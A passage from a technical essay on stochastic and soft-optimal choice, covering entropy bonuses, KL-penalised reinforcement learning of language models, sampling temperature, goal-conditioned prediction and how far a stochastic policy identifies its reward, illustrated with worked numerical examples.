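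The argument is only as convincing as IIA for values, which Pitis calls a strong assumption on which much of the result depends. Pitis gives two substitutes. One is that a small increase in an action's Q-value raises the value of the choice at a rate equal to the action's probability. The other is that the bonus is a sum of separate terms, one for each action. Given the remaining axioms, all three assumptions are equivalent, so the substitutes are not independent evidence for the result.

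Pitis also acknowledges that the theorem assumes the value of choosing without explaining it. Like the argument from odds, the theorem does not determine β or cover choices between two actions.

Identical buttons raise a further doubt about the premise. Being able to choose is valuable when the agent may learn something before it acts. If two options are each worth 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of each other, either one has an expected value of 0.5, but picking after seeing both values is worth 0.75. Ordinary expected utility already accounts for this gain. If the two options are copies, seeing their values first doesn't help, and the choice is worth 0.5. Yet IIA for values requires that removing one of two identical buttons lower the value of the choice by (log 2)/β, the same amount as removing one of two quite different options of equal value. The theorem shows which assumptions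 lead to the bonus, but it gives little reason to think that a rational agent must have one.

### Randomising on purpose

The economist Mark Machina suggested in 1985 that people may randomise because they prefer a mixture of two lotteries to either one alone. Such preferences violate Independence, but they can be complete, stable and transitive. *Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2019) turns this idea into a general model. The agent considers every mixture of the available options and chooses the one whose distribution over final outcomes it likes best. It does not value randomness for its own sake, so it gains nothing from extra buttons that lead to the same outcome, and it is indifferent between randomising itself and letting an outside coin flip decide with the same odds.

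In one version of the model, the agent has several utility functions. For each one, it works out the sure amount of money that would be as good as the lottery, and it cautiously judges the lottery by the lowest of these amounts. A simplified example shows why it might mix options. Suppose the agent judges every lottery by the lower of two scores. Option p scores 10 and 0, q scores 0 and 10, and r scores 4 and 4. Mixing p and q equally gives 5 and 5, so when all three are available the agent takes p and q half the time each. Without q, any use of p pulls the second score below 4, so the agent always takes r.

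Adding q therefore raises the probability of p from 0 to 1/2. This violates regularity, the condition that adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that any agent of this kind must violate regularity somewhere if it randomises for any reason other than indifference. Softmax choice always satisfies regularity, as does choice under all the bonuses that Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki considered, including entropy. A soft-optimal agent therefore does not randomise for Machina's reason, even though both kinds of agent randomise deliberately.

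Agranov and Ortoleva (2017), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, tested whether people randomise on purpose. They asked 80 students to choose repeatedly between pairs of lotteries and paid them for one randomly selected decision. In one part, the repetitions of a question were far apart and the students did not know about them. In another, the students knew in advance that each question would come three times in a row. If inconsistent answers came only from changing moods or errors in judging the lotteries, they should have disappeared when the repetitions were consecutive.

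When the repetitions were far apart, 90% of the students changed their answer at least once, and 71% did so when they were consecutive. 61% changed answers in both parts, which Agranov and Ortoleva took to fit only deliberate randomising. Another 23% changed answers only when the repetitions were far apart, which fits random preferences or errors, and 6% never changed an answer. On some questions students could pay 5 cents for a coin flip, and 29% did so at least once.

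The results also count against softmax as a model of these students. Almost all the inconsistency came from questions where neither lottery was clearly better. One such question paired an equal chance of 38, 38, 38 or 77 tokens with an equal chance of 16, 16, 94 or 94, and the expected values differed by 7.25 tokens. In a question where one lottery was clearly better, that lottery paid 17 or 18 tokens and the other always paid 17, so the expected values differed by only 0.5. A softmax rule based on expected value would make the students' choices nearly even there, but they almost always took the better lottery.

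The evidence for deliberate randomising depends on the assumption that people's tastes stay the same between consecutive questions they know to be identical. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their data are also compatible with a random utility model in which tastes change even that quickly. This possibility matters more for neural networks, because a fresh random draw picks a network's action every time. If a network gave different answers to the same question asked three times in a row, that would not show that it randomises on purpose.

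Later studies have used more direct tests. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) reports that 53% of participants in one experiment let a free coin flip decide for them. In another, participants chose the probability of getting a sure amount rather than an even chance of $20. On average, they wanted to randomise for all sure amounts between $5.30 and $12. Some people also randomise even when doing so leads to strictly worse outcomes, which Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' model does not allow.

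Researchers still disagree about the cause. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, replicated the inconsistency and found that neither difficulty nor cognitive load could explain it. But Adeney, in *Motivating Mixtures*, designed an experiment to separate the main explanations of why people choose mixtures, and found that noise in their choices accounted for most cases and preferences of Machina's kind for only a small share.

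### One utility function per choice

An agent may also maximise expected utility perfectly on each occasion but use a different utility function each time. Gul and Pesendorfer (2006), in *Random Expected Utility*, showed that choice probabilities fit this description exactly when they meet four conditions:

- Mixture continuity: the probabilities change smoothly as the lotteries on offer are mixed in different proportions.
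- Monotonicity: this is regularity under another name.
- Extremeness: the agent never picks a lottery that is a mixture of other available lotteries.
- Linearity: mixing every option with the same lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

Linearity is the Independence axiom applied to choice probabilities, and softmax violates it. With β = 1, a softmax agent choosing between options with utilities 1 and 0 picks the better one 73% of the time. If each option is replaced with a coin flip between it and the same third prize, the difference in expected utility falls to 0.5, and the agent picks the better option only 62% of the time. A random expected-utility agent would still pick it 73% of the time, because halving a difference does not change its sign under any utility function.

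Softmax also violates extremeness. Given options worth 3 and 0 and a coin flip between them worth 1.5, a softmax agent with β = 1 chooses the coin flip about 18% of the time. This happens because Gumbel noise gives the coin flip its own random draw, when its value should be the average of the two options' noisy values. The students who paid for a coin flip cannot have been random expected-utility agents either, no matter when their tastes changed.

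If the random draws attach to actions rather than outcomes, as in the Gumbel model, the soft value is a kind of expected utility. Pitis notes that it equals, up to a constant, the expected value of the maximum, over actions, of value plus noise. An agent that sees its draws before it chooses is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser whose outcomes include its momentary tastes, and it does benefit from having more actions. But it has to draw a separate taste for each of two identical buttons, which is hard to justify.

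### Telling the accounts apart

The behaviour of an agent with an entropy bonus is the same whether we describe the bonus as extra reward, as the value of choosing or as the benefit of fresh tastes. No experiment on its choices could separate these descriptions. The other accounts make different predictions:

| Account | Prefers two identical buttons to one | A new option can make an existing one more likely | Mixing every option with the same lottery can change the odds |
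|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax errors | No | No | Yes |
| Entropy bonus | Yes | No | Yes |
| Deliberate mixing | No | Yes | Yes |
| One utility function per choice | No | No | No |

An observer needs to vary the options to use these tests, because the probabilities in a single situation, such as 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, are compatible with every row.

### Trading with a noisy agent

Coherence arguments are a common reason for expecting capable agents to maximise expected utility. They are meant to show that an agent whose preferences violate the axioms will accept a series of deals that is sure to leave it worse off. For instance, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a small fee for each swap until it is back to its original option with less money.

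Suppose an agent values A and B equally, and a trader repeatedly offers to swap the one it holds for the other, charging a fee of c. A strict expected-utility maximiser always refuses. An agent that makes softmax errors accepts with probability 1/(1 + exp(βc)), so it loses c/(1 + exp(βc)) per offer on average. The trader does best with a fee of about 1.28/β, which the agent accepts 22% of the time, losing an average of 0.28/β per offer. At β = 1, the agent loses about 28 on average over a hundred offers. It is almost certain to lose something, since the chance that it refuses all hundred is about 2 in 100 billion.

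An agent with an entropy bonus responds to each offer in the same way but values the trader's visits differently. At β = 1, the option to accept or refuse an offer at the trader's best fee adds 0.25 to its soft value, even though it loses an average of 0.28 in fees. So it would pay to meet the trader, whereas an agent that knew it made errors would pay to avoid the meeting. Whether the trader is exploiting it depends on whether we count the entropy as a real benefit, because judged by outcomes alone the agent loses money and gets nothing in return.

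An agent that draws a new utility function for each choice is also vulnerable. If it strongly prefers A half the time and B the other half, it accepts about half the offers to swap one for the other for a fee. Each swap is reasonable given its tastes at the time, and may be worth the fee if the agent enjoys the item before its tastes change. If only what it holds at the end matters, the fees are a pure loss.

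The deliberate mixer with two scores faces a more certain loss. After its coin flip lands on p, it holds an option whose lower score is 0, while another flip would be worth 5. If it considers only future outcomes, it will give up 1 to flip again, and it will be in the same position whichever way the coin lands. It can avoid this loss by treating the original flip as part of its plan and accepting the result.

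Coherence arguments concern preferences and assume that the agent always takes what it prefers, so they do not directly address choice frequencies. If an agent picks A over B 70% of the time, the axioms alone do not determine whether that is coherent. We could define an agent's preferred option as the one it picks more than half the time. A softmax agent's preferences over expected utilities then satisfy all four axioms, yet the agent still loses money to the trader. By the same definition, an agent that draws its utility function at random can have cyclic preferences even though every draw is coherent. If it ranks the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often, it picks A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each. An agent's losses to a trader are therefore weak evidence about whether it has a coherent goal. For a softmax agent, the average loss per swap offer is at most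 0.28/β, which may be negligible if β is high enough relative to the stakes.

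## Networks tuned or conditioned from a prior policy

Reinforcement learning on a language model usually starts from a network that can already write. Earlier training on text has given it a probability for every possible reply to a prompt, and these probabilities form the reference policy, π0. To keep the network from straying too far from π0, engineers can subtract a KL penalty from the reward. The objective is then

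Σ π(y)r(y) − (1/β) Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π0(y))

where y is a whole reply and r(y) is its reward. (Language-model papers often write β for the penalty's coefficient, which is 1/β here.) Ortega and Braun's agent, which pays for deliberation, faces the same problem, so the solution has the same form:

π*(y) = π0(y) exp(βr(y)) / Z

Z is the sum of the numerators over all replies. Taking logs gives r(y) = (1/β)(log(π*(y)/π0(y)) + log Z). When we put this into the objective, the reference probabilities cancel and leave

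(1/β)(log Z − Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π*(y)))

The last sum is the KL divergence of π from π*, so π* is the unique optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) also concludes from this form that if a network cannot represent π* exactly, its best policy is the one with the smallest divergence from π*.

### Habit and goal

Suppose a model answers a certain question vaguely 90% of the time and precisely 10% of the time. Engineers then train it with a reward of 1 for the precise answer and 0 for the vague one. At the optimum, the probability of the precise answer is:

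| β | Precise answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 5 | 94% |

The log-odds between two replies are their log-odds under π0 plus β times their difference in reward, so the policy combines the habits of π0 with the goal set by the reward. The precise answer has the higher reward, but the vague one stays more likely until β exceeds log 9 ≈ 2.2.

The reference policy can also make a goal look stronger than it is. If it had favoured the precise answer by 9 to 1, the trained model would give that answer 96% of the time at β = 1. An observer who assumed plain softmax would infer that the precise answer is worth 3.2 more than the vague one. The true difference is 1, and the other 2.2 comes from the reference policy. Separating the effect of the reward from that of the reference policy requires access to π0.

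### A Bayesian reading

The formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats π0 as a prior over replies and exp(βr) as the evidence from the reward. In the example, the prior odds are 9 to 1 for the vague answer, and the evidence at β = 1 favours the precise one by 2.7 to 1. The posterior odds are therefore 3.3 to 1 for the vague answer. Setting β = 2 is equivalent to updating on the same evidence twice.

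Korbak and colleagues think this Bayesian view describes the training better than reward maximisation does. Without the penalty, the optimal network would give the single highest-reward reply every time, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Related methods that move a network towards a target distribution, without maximising a reward, get comparable results. They conclude that the method works because it matches the target. However, both descriptions give the same π*, so behaviour at the optimum is not evidence for one over the other. They concede that the Bayesian view does not explain some regularities of real training, such as reward rising roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

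Someone could obtain the same policy without training by drawing replies from the reference model and keeping each with a probability proportional to exp(βr). Keeping every precise answer and 37% of the vague ones yields 23% precise answers, as in the table. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses this equivalence to simulate reinforcement learning for black-box agents. In such a system, the reward is in the filter and the network is unchanged. The replies still have the same probabilities as those of a network trained to the optimum, so the probabilities alone do not show whether the network itself represents the goal.

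### The implied reward

Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = (1/β) log(π*(y)/π0(y)) + a constant for each prompt

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) turned this into a training method in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The method uses people's choices between two replies and assumes that the probability of each choice follows a softmax of the replies' rewards. That probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so the constant cancels. Engineers can then replace each reward with (1/β) log(π/π0) and train the network to predict the choices, without a separate reward model.

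In our example at β = 1, the vague answer falls from 90% to 77%, a log ratio of −0.16, and the precise answer rises from 10% to 23%, a log ratio of 0.84. The precise answer's log ratio is higher by 1, which is the true difference in reward. The raw log-probabilities differ by 1.2 in favour of the vague answer.

The implied reward is easy to overinterpret because, like the reward functions that Cao and colleagues constructed, it exists even for a network that engineers fine-tuned only to imitate a single novelist. The log ratio is evidence about a goal only if we know that training used this reference policy and came close to the optimum.

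*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that the log ratio of a single token (word-piece), divided by β, equals the token's own reward plus the change in soft value it causes. A token can therefore have a high log ratio because it leads towards good endings, even if it earns no reward itself.

### What recent training recipes optimise

The closed form assumes a KL penalty, a fixed reference policy and training that reaches the optimum. Many recent training recipes drop the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several replies to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The original version included the penalty. *MiMo* (2025) removes it and reports that training stayed stable. *Olmo 3* (2025) also removes it, describes this as common practice and reports no over-optimisation. *Aryabhata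 2* (2026) removes it because the reference model and the model in training did not both fit in the available memory.

Other recipes keep the penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) uses one with a corrected estimate of the divergence, but reports that the best strength varies by domain and that mathematics can benefit from a weak penalty or none. In controlled experiments for *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without the penalty got worse during training when the reward came only at the end.

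The penalty equals an entropy bonus of weight 1/β plus a bonus for replies that are likely under π0, so removing the penalty also removes the entropy bonus. The final objective in *Olmo 3* does not replace that entropy bonus with another.

Without a penalty, the objective may not determine a single policy. Dymetman considers pass/fail rewards, which are common in training on mathematics and code. In one example, a model has five possible replies, with reference probabilities of 10%, 22%, 18%, 25% and 25%, and only the first three are correct. A policy that always gives the first reply has an expected reward of 1, and so does any mixture of the first three. The network's starting point and the details of training determine which of these policies it learns.

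With a penalty, π* approaches the reference policy restricted to correct replies as β grows, which here gives them probabilities of 20%, 44% and 36%. For pass/fail rewards, β equals the increase in the log-odds of passing, so raising the pass rate from 50% to 99% takes a β of log 99 ≈ 4.6.

This gives a quick check on whether a real network has reached its optimum. *Target Policy Optimization* used a penalty coefficient of 0.001 on school mathematics problems, which means β = 1000. If a correct answer earns 1, the optimal policy would practically never fail a problem that the reference model had any realistic chance of solving. A network that still fails such problems is far from π*, and the β that fits its behaviour in the formula is not the one its engineers set.

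A network that cannot represent π* may also lose variety. Dymetman compares two imperfect policies for the five replies. The first is correct 93% of the time and nearly keeps the reference proportions among the correct replies. The second is correct 98% of the time but gives the third reply 88% of the time. Once β exceeds about 16, the second policy scores higher on the objective because its 5-point gain in correctness outweighs its larger penalty. This could explain why reinforcement learning often raises a model's accuracy on a single try but lowers its chance of solving a problem at least once in many tries. The evidence for this explanation is a mathematical argument and a toy experiment, and other causes may contribute.

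The reference policy may also change during training. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, measures the penalty from the earlier version of the network that generated the training data. Each step then has a closed form, but the effects of the steps accumulate. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) derives the cumulative effect when the reference is reset to the latest policy every round. If each round reaches its optimum, the policy after m rounds is proportional to π0 exp(mβr), the same as after one round with β m times larger. In our example, three rounds at β = 1 raise the probability of the precise answer to 23%, then 45%, then 69%, matching the table's rows for β = 1, 2 and 3.

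A penalty of this kind limits how far the policy can move in each round, but not over training as a whole. Stopping early then limits the total change, as a fixed penalty would. Even with a fixed reference, explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping at a chosen KL divergence, according to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). For many current networks, β therefore describes at best how far training had gone when it stopped.

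### Sampling temperature and whole replies

Rewards usually apply to whole replies, while the sampling temperature applies to each token. Suppose a model's first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. A has two equally likely continuations and B has one, so the three complete replies have probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4.

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. If we do this token by token, B's probability becomes 0.16/(0.36 + 0.16) = 0.31. If we do it over whole replies, it becomes 0.16/(0.09 + 0.09 + 0.16) = 0.47.

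| Temperature | B, token by token | B, over whole replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| Near 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two methods move in opposite directions because, as Karan and Du (2025) explain in *Reasoning with Sampling*, they square probabilities at different stages. The token-by-token method adds up the probabilities of all replies that start with A and then squares the sum, whereas the whole-reply method squares each reply's probability before adding. The first method therefore favours tokens with many continuations of lower probability, and the second favours tokens that lead to a few very likely replies.

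*Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) expresses the difference as a correction for future tokens. In our example, the whole-reply method multiplies A's weight of 0.36 by 0.5, the sum of its continuations' squared probabilities, and B's weight of 0.16 by 1. On the last token, the methods agree because no tokens follow. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that the methods agree fully if and only if the rescaling factors, multiplied along a reply, give the same product for every reply. Real text will almost never meet this condition.

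So even if a network's replies follow a softmax of their rewards at temperature 1, they generally will not at any other token temperature. Lowering the temperature also strengthens the effect of the prior policy along with that of the reward. For example, the trained model answers precisely 23% of the time at β = 1. If each answer is a single token, doubling β would raise this to 45%, but halving the temperature would lower it to 8%, because the vague answer was already more likely.

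Karan and Du also tested whole-reply sharpening on three small models that had not been trained with reinforcement learning. Their method repeatedly rewrites part of a reply and accepts or rejects the change according to the reply's probability. Although it uses no reward, it nearly matched reinforcement learning with GRPO on mathematics problems and beat it on a programming test. Much of the apparent effect of the reward may therefore already be present in the reference policy's probabilities.

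### Conditioning on success

Engineers can also get goal-directed behaviour from a network that has only learned to predict, by conditioning its prediction of the next action on the attempt ending in success. Decision Transformers, for example, generate actions conditioned on a desired total reward.

*Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2026) uses a mountain race to show what can go wrong. A runner chooses between a ridge and a forest, and each path then forks. On the ridge, one branch leads to certain success and the other into a chasm. In the forest, both branches lead to a slower finish, which counts as a success with probability 3/4. The predictor has learned from runners who choose at random.

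A random runner succeeds half the time after taking the ridge and three quarters of the time after taking the forest. By Bayes' rule, a successful runner took the ridge with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.75) = 0.4. But an agent that conditions on success at every step always takes the safe branch at the ridge's fork, so it always succeeds on the ridge. If it accounts for this when choosing a route, it takes the ridge with probability 1/(1 + 0.75) ≈ 0.57, whereas a reward maximiser would always take the ridge.

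The agent's first choice relies on a wrong forecast of its second choice, so an observer who saw the agent choose the forest 60% of the time might wrongly conclude that the forest offers a better chance of success. More accurate prediction would not fix this, because the forecast is correct for the runners in the data.

The figure of 0.4 is also the optimum for an agent with β = 1 that incurs a KL penalty for departing from random choice, if its reward is the log of the probability of success. Always taking the safe branch incurs a penalty of log 2, which halves the ridge's weight. So the same behaviour can come from an agent that overlooks its later competence or from one that foresees it but incurs a penalty for using it.

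### Incoherence and retraining

Karwowski and Douglas measure the mismatch with a quantity they call incoherence. For a policy π, they define a second policy that chooses each action with probability proportional to p^β, where p is the probability of success if the agent takes that action and then follows π. The incoherence of π is its KL divergence from this second policy, summed over the steps and averaged over the situations that π leads to. At β = 1, the policy that takes the ridge with probability 0.4 has an incoherence of 0.059, and the policy that takes it with probability 4/7 (about 0.57) has an incoherence of zero. The 4/7 policy still takes the forest 43% of the time, so a coherent policy need not be optimal.

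A natural remedy is to retrain the predictor on the agent's own actions, failures included, and condition on success again. Repeating this gives:

| Rounds of conditioning | Takes the ridge | Succeeds | Incoherence at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 85% | 0.059 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 87% | 0.021 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 89% | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 92% | 0.024 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 97% | 0.26 |

Each round shifts probability towards actions that succeed more often than average, so the chance of success never falls. Karwowski and Douglas prove this in general. They also prove that the policy converges to an optimal one if the original predictor gave every action some probability.

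At a fixed β of 1, incoherence falls at first, then rises as the policy becomes sharper than β = 1 allows. The theorem covers only the limit in which the number of rounds and β grow together. If β equals the number of rounds, incoherence in this example falls from 0.059 after one round to 0.018 after ten. In experiments on 140 small random decision processes, with four rounds each, β = 1 and no neural networks, success and coherence rose together, with an average correlation of 0.98.

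When actions have deterministic outcomes, retraining amounts to lowering the temperature. Each round multiplies the probability of a complete path by that path's chance of success, so k rounds multiply it by that chance to the kth power. This is the closed form with β = k and the log of the chance of success as the reward. In the race, the ridge has one successful path and the forest has two, so the ridge's probability after k rounds is 1/(1 + 2 × 0.75^k), which gives the second column of the table.

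Repeated retraining and raising β are no longer equivalent when chance affects the outcome after the agent acts. Suppose a gamble is equally likely to lead to certain success or certain failure, while a steady option always leads to a 0.6 chance of success. If the prior policy chooses each half the time, ten rounds of retraining weight the gamble by 0.5^10 and the steady option by 0.6^10, so the gamble's probability falls to 0.14. Lowering the temperature by raising β to 10 instead applies the power to each outcome before averaging. The weights are then 0.5 and 0.6^10, and the gamble's probability rises to 0.99. This makes the policy too optimistic about luck, as softmax over whole trajectories does.

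A language model that only writes text acts in a deterministic environment, because each token just extends the reply. Zhang notes that the environment is no longer deterministic when the model uses tools with unpredictable outputs. Retraining such an agent for more rounds can then lead it to the opposite choice from lowering its temperature.

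## What a stochastic policy reveals about its reward

In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer infers a reward function that would explain an agent's behaviour. The task is easiest when the agent is exactly soft-optimal and the observer knows every action probability, β, the discount factor and the environment's transition probabilities. Even then, the policy leaves much of the reward undetermined.

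Randomness in the policy helps this observer infer the reward. If an agent always takes the same action in a state, the observer learns only that no other action is better. As Cao and colleagues point out, any positive reward for the chosen action and zero for the rest would explain the behaviour. A constant reward would also explain it, because every action is then optimal. A soft-optimal agent's action probabilities also show how much better one action is than another, because the log of the odds between two actions, divided by β, equals the difference in their soft Q-values.

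This advantage fades as behaviour becomes nearly deterministic. At β = 1, an action worth 20 less than the best one has a probability of about 2 in a billion. An observer who counts choices will probably never see it, so will learn only that the gap is large.

A soft Q-value combines the reward for an action with the value of what follows. The main obstacle to inferring the reward is that the policy's probabilities, even when known perfectly, don't determine how much comes from each.

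### The set of possible rewards

Suppose a policy π gives every action a nonzero probability, and pick any number v(s) for each state. Cao and colleagues proved that π is soft-optimal for the reward

r(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′)

and that no other reward makes π soft-optimal with v as the soft value.

If we treat v as the soft value when computing the soft Q-values, the last term of the reward cancels, which leaves Q(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s). The probabilities in each state sum to 1, so (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s,a)) = v(s), and v satisfies the soft Bellman equation. That equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, so v is the soft value, and the soft-optimal policy, exp(β(Q − v)), is π. Conversely, if π is soft-optimal for some reward with soft value v, solving π(a|s) = exp(β(Q(s,a) − v(s))) for the reward gives the formula above. The formula therefore covers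 every reward for which π is soft-optimal.

With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent ones, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. That leaves n free numbers, one for each state.

Cao and colleagues fitted a reward to a policy from six random starting points, in a problem with 10 states, 5 actions and a randomly generated true reward. With those dimensions, the policy supplied 40 of the 50 numbers needed to determine the reward. The fits reproduced the policy almost perfectly but did not recover the true reward.

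### Two rooms and two levers

Suppose a building has a warm room and a cold room. Each room has a green lever, which takes the agent to the warm room for the next step, and a red lever, which takes it to the cold room. The agent pulls the green lever 80% of the time in both rooms. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, three choices of v give these rewards:

| Room and lever | v = 0 in both rooms | v = 1.54 in warm, 0 in cold | v = 0 in warm, 10 in cold |
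|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, green | −0.22 | −0.07 | −0.22 |
| Warm, red | −1.61 | −0.07 | −10.61 |
| Cold, green | −0.22 | −1.61 | 9.78 |
| Cold, red | −1.61 | −1.61 | −0.61 |

Under the first reward, only the colour of the lever matters, and green is worth 1.39 more than red. Under the second, only the room matters, and each step in the warm room is worth 1.54 more than a step in the cold one. Under the third, the cold room is better to be in, but the agent usually leaves it because pulling the green lever there earns so much reward.

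All three rewards produce the same behaviour in this building, but different behaviour if an electrician swaps the levers' effects and the agent adjusts. With the first reward, the agent still pulls green 80% of the time. With the second, it pulls red 80% of the time, because red now leads to the warm room. With the third, it almost always pulls green, which now earns more and also leads to the cold room.

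### What the possible rewards have in common

The choice of v matters less for whole paths than for single steps. When we add up the discounted rewards along a path, the −γv(s′) from one step cancels the v(s′) from the next. In a deterministic environment, the difference in total reward between two paths from the same starting state therefore doesn't depend on v.

Changing v is a form of potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999. They proved that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, for any function Φ of the state, does not change which policies maximise reward. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues, 2022) extended this result to soft-optimal policies, including those with a KL penalty. With a KL penalty, log π(a|s) in the formula becomes log(π(a|s)/π0(a|s)).

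An observer who knows that an agent is soft-optimal can therefore work out what a strict reward maximiser with the same reward would do in the same environment. At β = 1, the soft-optimal agent in the corridor-and-room example enters the room 71% of the time. Setting v = 0 gives the corridor path a total reward of log 0.29 ≈ −1.23 and each path through the room a total reward of log 0.71 + log 0.25 ≈ −1.73. The corridor is better by 0.5, which is the true difference, so a strict maximiser would take the corridor even though the soft-optimal agent usually enters the room.

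The reward is even less determined if it can depend on the next state as well as the current state and action. We can move reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the policy, as long as the action's average reward stays the same (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*). For example, an action that always earns 1 leads to the same behaviour as one that earns 2 or 0 on a fair coin flip. The difference would matter only if the coin became biased.

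Skalse and colleagues argue that ambiguity about the reward is harmless when every remaining reward leads to the same answer to the question at hand. The rewards in the table all imply the same behaviour for a reward maximiser in the original building, but they imply different behaviour for the agent after the levers' effects are swapped.

### A reward for any behaviour

Setting v = 0 everywhere gives the reward (1/β) log π(a|s), which restates the policy by assigning higher rewards to more likely actions. Every policy without zero probabilities, including that of a network with random weights, is soft-optimal for the reward computed from it in this way. The average reward in each state is −(1/β)H(π), which the entropy bonus cancels exactly, so all states have the same value.

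A perfect fit of the maximum-entropy model is therefore no evidence that a network has a goal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a closely related result about a standard method of inferring rewards: if the allowed rewards are (1/β) log π for every policy π in some class, fitting a reward is equivalent to choosing the policy in that class that makes the observed actions most probable. The inferred reward then contains no information beyond the behaviour itself. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, call it "not particularly meaningful" to recover just any reward that induces the policy.

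An observer can make the fit a real test by restricting the allowed rewards in advance or by requiring one reward to explain behaviour under several conditions. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) takes the first approach by scoring a policy against a stated set of utility functions.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

A common restriction is that the reward depends on the state but not on the action. The agent's preference between two actions must then come entirely from where they lead:

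(1/β) log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)) = γ Σ (P(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,b)) v(s′)

Cao and colleagues proved that a state-only reward exists exactly when some v satisfies this equation for every state and every pair of actions. With 10 states and 5 actions, that gives 40 equations in the 10 values of v, so for most policies no v works. In our building the levers do the same thing in both rooms, so an agent with a state-only reward must pull green equally often in both. No state-only reward could explain an agent that pulls green 80% of the time in the warm room and 60% in the cold one.

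The original agent passes this test, and the equation has a unique solution, in which each step in the warm room is worth 1.54 more than one in the cold room. But an agent that cares only about the colour of the lever passes it too. An observer who assumes a state-only reward would fit that agent's behaviour perfectly but infer a completely wrong reward. The assumption therefore needs support other than the fit.

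Even if the assumption is correct, it may not determine the reward. Suppose day and night alternate whatever the agent does. Raising every daytime reward by c and lowering every night-time reward by c/γ changes no decision, so we can't tell from the agent's behaviour whether it prefers day or night. Cao and colleagues give a condition for deterministic environments. Two states are linked if there is a state from which the agent can reach either one in a single step. The policy determines a reward that depends only on the state, up to an added constant, exactly when chains of these links connect all the states. The day-night example fails this condition because no chain connects a daytime state to a night-time one.

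### Changing the environment or the discount factor

If the observer sees soft-optimal policies for the same reward and β in two environments, each policy gives a formula for the reward in terms of that environment's unknown soft values. The two formulas must agree for every state and action. With n states and k actions, this gives nk equations for 2n unknown soft values, which is often enough to determine the reward up to an added constant.

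Let x be the extra reward for pulling green instead of red, and y the extra reward for a step in the warm room. The log-odds of pulling green are x + 0.9y = 1.39 in the original building and x − 0.9y after the swap. If the agent still pulls green 80% of the time after the swap, y = 0 and only the lever matters. If it does so 20% of the time, x = 0 and only the room matters. At 50%, both matter, with x = 0.69 and y = 0.77.

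The second environment can also show that no reward fits. If one did, swapping the levers' effects would change the log-odds by the same amount in both rooms. An agent that switched to red in the warm room but kept favouring green in the cold one could not be soft-optimal for the same reward in both buildings.

Changing the discount factor can also help identify the reward. If γ fell from 0.9 to 0.5, an agent that cares only about the lever would still pull green 80% of the time, while one that cares only about the room would do so 68% of the time. In an experiment with 10 states, Cao and colleagues added a second policy with γ = 0.25 to the original with γ = 0.95. Fitting a reward to both policies then consistently recovered the true reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

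A known deadline can have the same effect with a single agent. On the last step the future doesn't matter, so an agent that cares only about the room pulls each lever with probability 1/2, while one that cares only about the lever still prefers green. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour up to a deadline identifies the reward up to a constant if the agent can move around the environment in sufficiently varied ways. The proof requires the reward to stay the same over time. If the reward can change, behaviour again leaves the free numbers undetermined at every step. Shehab and colleagues then choose the reward that changes least often, which is an assumption about simplicity.

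### When a second environment does not help

Two environments fail to identify the reward exactly when there are functions v₁ and v₂, not constant across states, for which

v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ P₁(s′|s,a) v₁(s′) = v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ P₂(s′|s,a) v₂(s′)

for every state and action. Adding this common quantity to the reward changes neither policy.

For example, suppose the levers are unreliable. Green leads to the warm room 90% of the time and red 30% of the time. In a second building, the figures are 70% and 10%. The transition probabilities differ, but in both buildings choosing green over red raises the chance of reaching the warm room by 60 percentage points. An agent that cares about the room therefore behaves the same way in both, and so does one that cares about the lever. A second building with figures of 90% and 10% would distinguish the two agents, because the choice of lever would matter more there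 than in the first building to an agent that cares about the room.

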